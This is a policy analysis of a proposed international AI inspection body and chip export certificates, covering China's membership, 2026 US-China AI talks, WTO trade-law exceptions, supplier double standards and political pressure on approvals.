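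The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoids this by automatically adopting a panel's ruling unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the IAIO did the same, its inspectors' findings would stand unless the whole board objected, and no single power could protect an ally's certificate. The board could then do little about a flawed inspection, so the IAIO would need a separate appeals process. Powerful states might also refuse to join a body they could not control.

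### Should China be a member?

In aviation, rival powers had less to lose by cooperating. A safer Chinese airline does the United States no harm, and an inspector who reads its maintenance records learns little about China's air force. Inspecting an AI firm can expose valuable methods, and the same chips can serve a bank or an army. Trager and colleagues still see some common ground among the permanent members of the UN Security Council. All want to prevent a global catastrophe, and none wants smaller groups to gain the means to threaten it, for example by downloading a powerful model.

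Even that second interest could cause disagreement. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A standard that restricted publication would take away one of China's main ways of winning support abroad.

The main reason to include China is that a safety regime without it would leave out the strongest AI developers beyond American reach, whose accidents could harm people everywhere. Countries that depend on Chinese trade would also find it easier to join if China had joined. Contact with China also has some value for security. Former American officials say safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

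People who want to exclude China worry that membership would strengthen its claim to chips that its army could use. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. China could also use a board seat to delay standards it disliked, as could the United States.

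The two arguments are compatible, because a government can agree on safety rules with a country and still refuse to sell it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that a global minimum standard could exist alongside stricter rules among allies. China would then join the IAIO and need IAIO certification to receive exports, but certification alone would not be enough. This seems more realistic than either full access or exclusion. The drawback is that China would gain less by joining, though it would still get a say over the standards and easier access to other members' markets for its AI products.

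The offer of older chips might not add much. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while China built up its own chip industry. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly 900,000 American chips approved for Chinese companies by May, unless the companies bought few of them. Bessent also had a reason to play down the sales, since he was defending the administration's policy.

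### Where do US-China talks stand?

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, the two governments formally set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls them the AI dialogue.

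Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the plan was for the dialogue to share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session in November. After the presidents met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese government's news agency gave a broader version, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military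 Situations* (2026).

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That week, at a regional summit in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He may therefore prefer a deal between two governments to a body like the IAIO.

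So far, the talks seem to be separate from chip policy. The United States tightened its limits on chips and rented computing three days before the presidents met. Shared testing methods would help a future certifier more than anything else the two governments have discussed. If American and Chinese officials ran the same tests for dangerous capabilities, they would have part of a common standard, even if neither country let the other inspect its companies.

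### Would the conditions break trade law?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, binds all WTO members, including the United States, China and Malaysia. Article XI lets members tax exports but generally forbids them to prohibit or restrict exports through quotas, licenses or other measures. In 1988, a GATT panel ruled against Japan under Article XI, partly because Japan took up to three months to issue some semiconductor export licenses. A rule that refuses chips to uncertified buyers would almost certainly breach Article XI unless an exception applied.

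One of the general exceptions in Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health," which suits a certificate about AI safety. Trager and colleagues say a panel judging necessity would consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think the dangers of AI would easily make the goal important enough. The other factors would depend on the certificate's design. A safety certificate that applied as strictly to a small university cluster as to one with 100,000 chips would be hard to defend, because a size threshold would restrict trade less and protect people almost as well.

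The measure must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The WTO's Appellate Body applied this test to a certification system in 1998, after the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The Appellate Body accepted the goal but found that the US had applied the rule unfairly. The US had demanded nearly the same methods that American boats used, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and refused certificates without giving reasons or a chance to appeal. It then agreed to accept programs that were comparably effective. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001.

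An IAIO safety certificate could probably meet these conditions if it let countries reach the standard in different ways and explained refusals. Trager and colleagues add that trade law favors measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. They also argue that the controls would be legitimate under the WTO's agreement on technical standards. This seems less certain for exports, because the agreement mainly concerns products' features and production, whereas an export certificate would concern what the buyer does.

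A security certificate needs a different defense because Article XX doesn't list national security. Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as when the action concerns trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations."

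The United States has long argued that each government may decide for itself when this exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel said that it could judge whether an emergency existed, but that a government could largely define its own security interests if it acted in good faith and its measures were plausibly connected to them. Russia won on that basis. In 2020, Saudi Arabia lost part of a case over Qatar because the panel saw no plausible link between Saudi security and the country's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari broadcasts. In 2022, panels rejected the American argument that the exception covered its steel and aluminum tariffs, because the situation was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

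| GATT provision | Safety certificate | Security certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Article XI | Needs an exception | Needs an exception |
| Article XX | The best defense, if the certifier treats similar countries alike | Weak, because national security is not on the list |
| Article XXI | Weak, unless the danger involves military supply or an actual emergency | The best defense, especially against military users |

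Under these rulings, the United States could easily defend a ban on selling chips to a company that works for the Chinese army. A limit on all companies with Chinese parents is harder to defend as a restriction on military supply, though Washington could argue that the army can get computing power from any of them. It would also be awkward to claim an emergency in relations with China when the president had just met its leader and American companies may sell H200s there. The condition that sales to China must not delay American orders looks more like protection for domestic buyers than a security measure, and a demand that the buyer's country invest in American data centers would be even harder to connect with security.

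A foreign government would struggle to enforce a WTO ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. China began a case against American chip controls in December 2022, and the US government replied that the WTO could not review national security decisions. WTO law therefore matters more for a new international regime, which needs many governments to see it as legitimate, than for American controls already in force.

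### Do the suppliers accept their own rules?

Chip-making countries would hold others to rules they don't always apply to themselves. The Malaysian company has to disclose its customers to a foreign supplier and government, while an American data center at home has no foreign government to satisfy. Even in Malaysia, an American-owned competitor doesn't need the country license. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met Security Level 3, which should stop criminal gangs. If that is still true, an exporting country that required Level 3 abroad would be asking for security its own leading companies lack. Many governments have long made a similar complaint about the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

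One reply is that nobody has a right to buy an H100. A supplier country that could refuse every sale does the buyer a favor by offering one with conditions, and it reasonably wants more assurance about chips that will be beyond the reach of its courts and police. This justifies some extra checks on foreign buyers but not a lower safety standard at home, because a dangerous model could harm both Americans and Malaysians whether it was trained in Texas or Kuala Lumpur.

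A better reply is to apply the same standard to everyone. Belfield would limit domestic companies' access to chips on similar terms, and the IAIO would have to certify the United States as well as Malaysia. But the penalties would still be unequal. Malaysia would lose its chips if it failed, while the United States would suffer only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers were willing to act against it, which is hard to imagine. The IAIO could reduce this inequality by inspecting the leading AI states first and publishing the results. Other governments would then at least know whether the suppliers met the standard, and could refuse to follow it if the suppliers did not.

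### Can approval stay out of politics?

A government that controls something valuable will be tempted to trade it for other things. The July rule for the Emirates led to accusations of such trading, including in the dispute over the investment firm MGX. A buyer's prospects can also depend on disagreements among American officials. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept it getting none. A Chinese data center could pass the same inspection twice but get chips only the first time because the president had changed his mind.

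Bargaining can be defended when the concession makes the chips more secure. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, and they might not have done so if the United States had been able to offer only a technical inspection. This argument does not justify concessions on unrelated matters, because other governments learn from them that they can trade favors for approval instead of improving their safeguards.

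Moving the decision to an international body would reduce this problem but not remove it. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. It ended the rankings in 2021, after investigators it had hired found that staff, under pressure from the bank's leadership, had altered data in ways that improved China's position. Governments cared about those rankings mainly because the rankings affected their reputations. They would have much more reason to interfere with a certificate that decided who received billions of dollars' worth of chips.

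A more modest solution is to separate the inspection from the decision to sell. The certifier would publish its finding by a fixed deadline, and an exporting government that refused a certified buyer would have to give its own reason. If BIS turned down the Malaysian company after a clean inspection, it could no longer blame the company's safeguards. It might cite only security concerns, and the company still wouldn't get its chips. But the company would keep its certificate and could show it to customers and other suppliers, and other governments could count how often Washington refused buyers who had passed.
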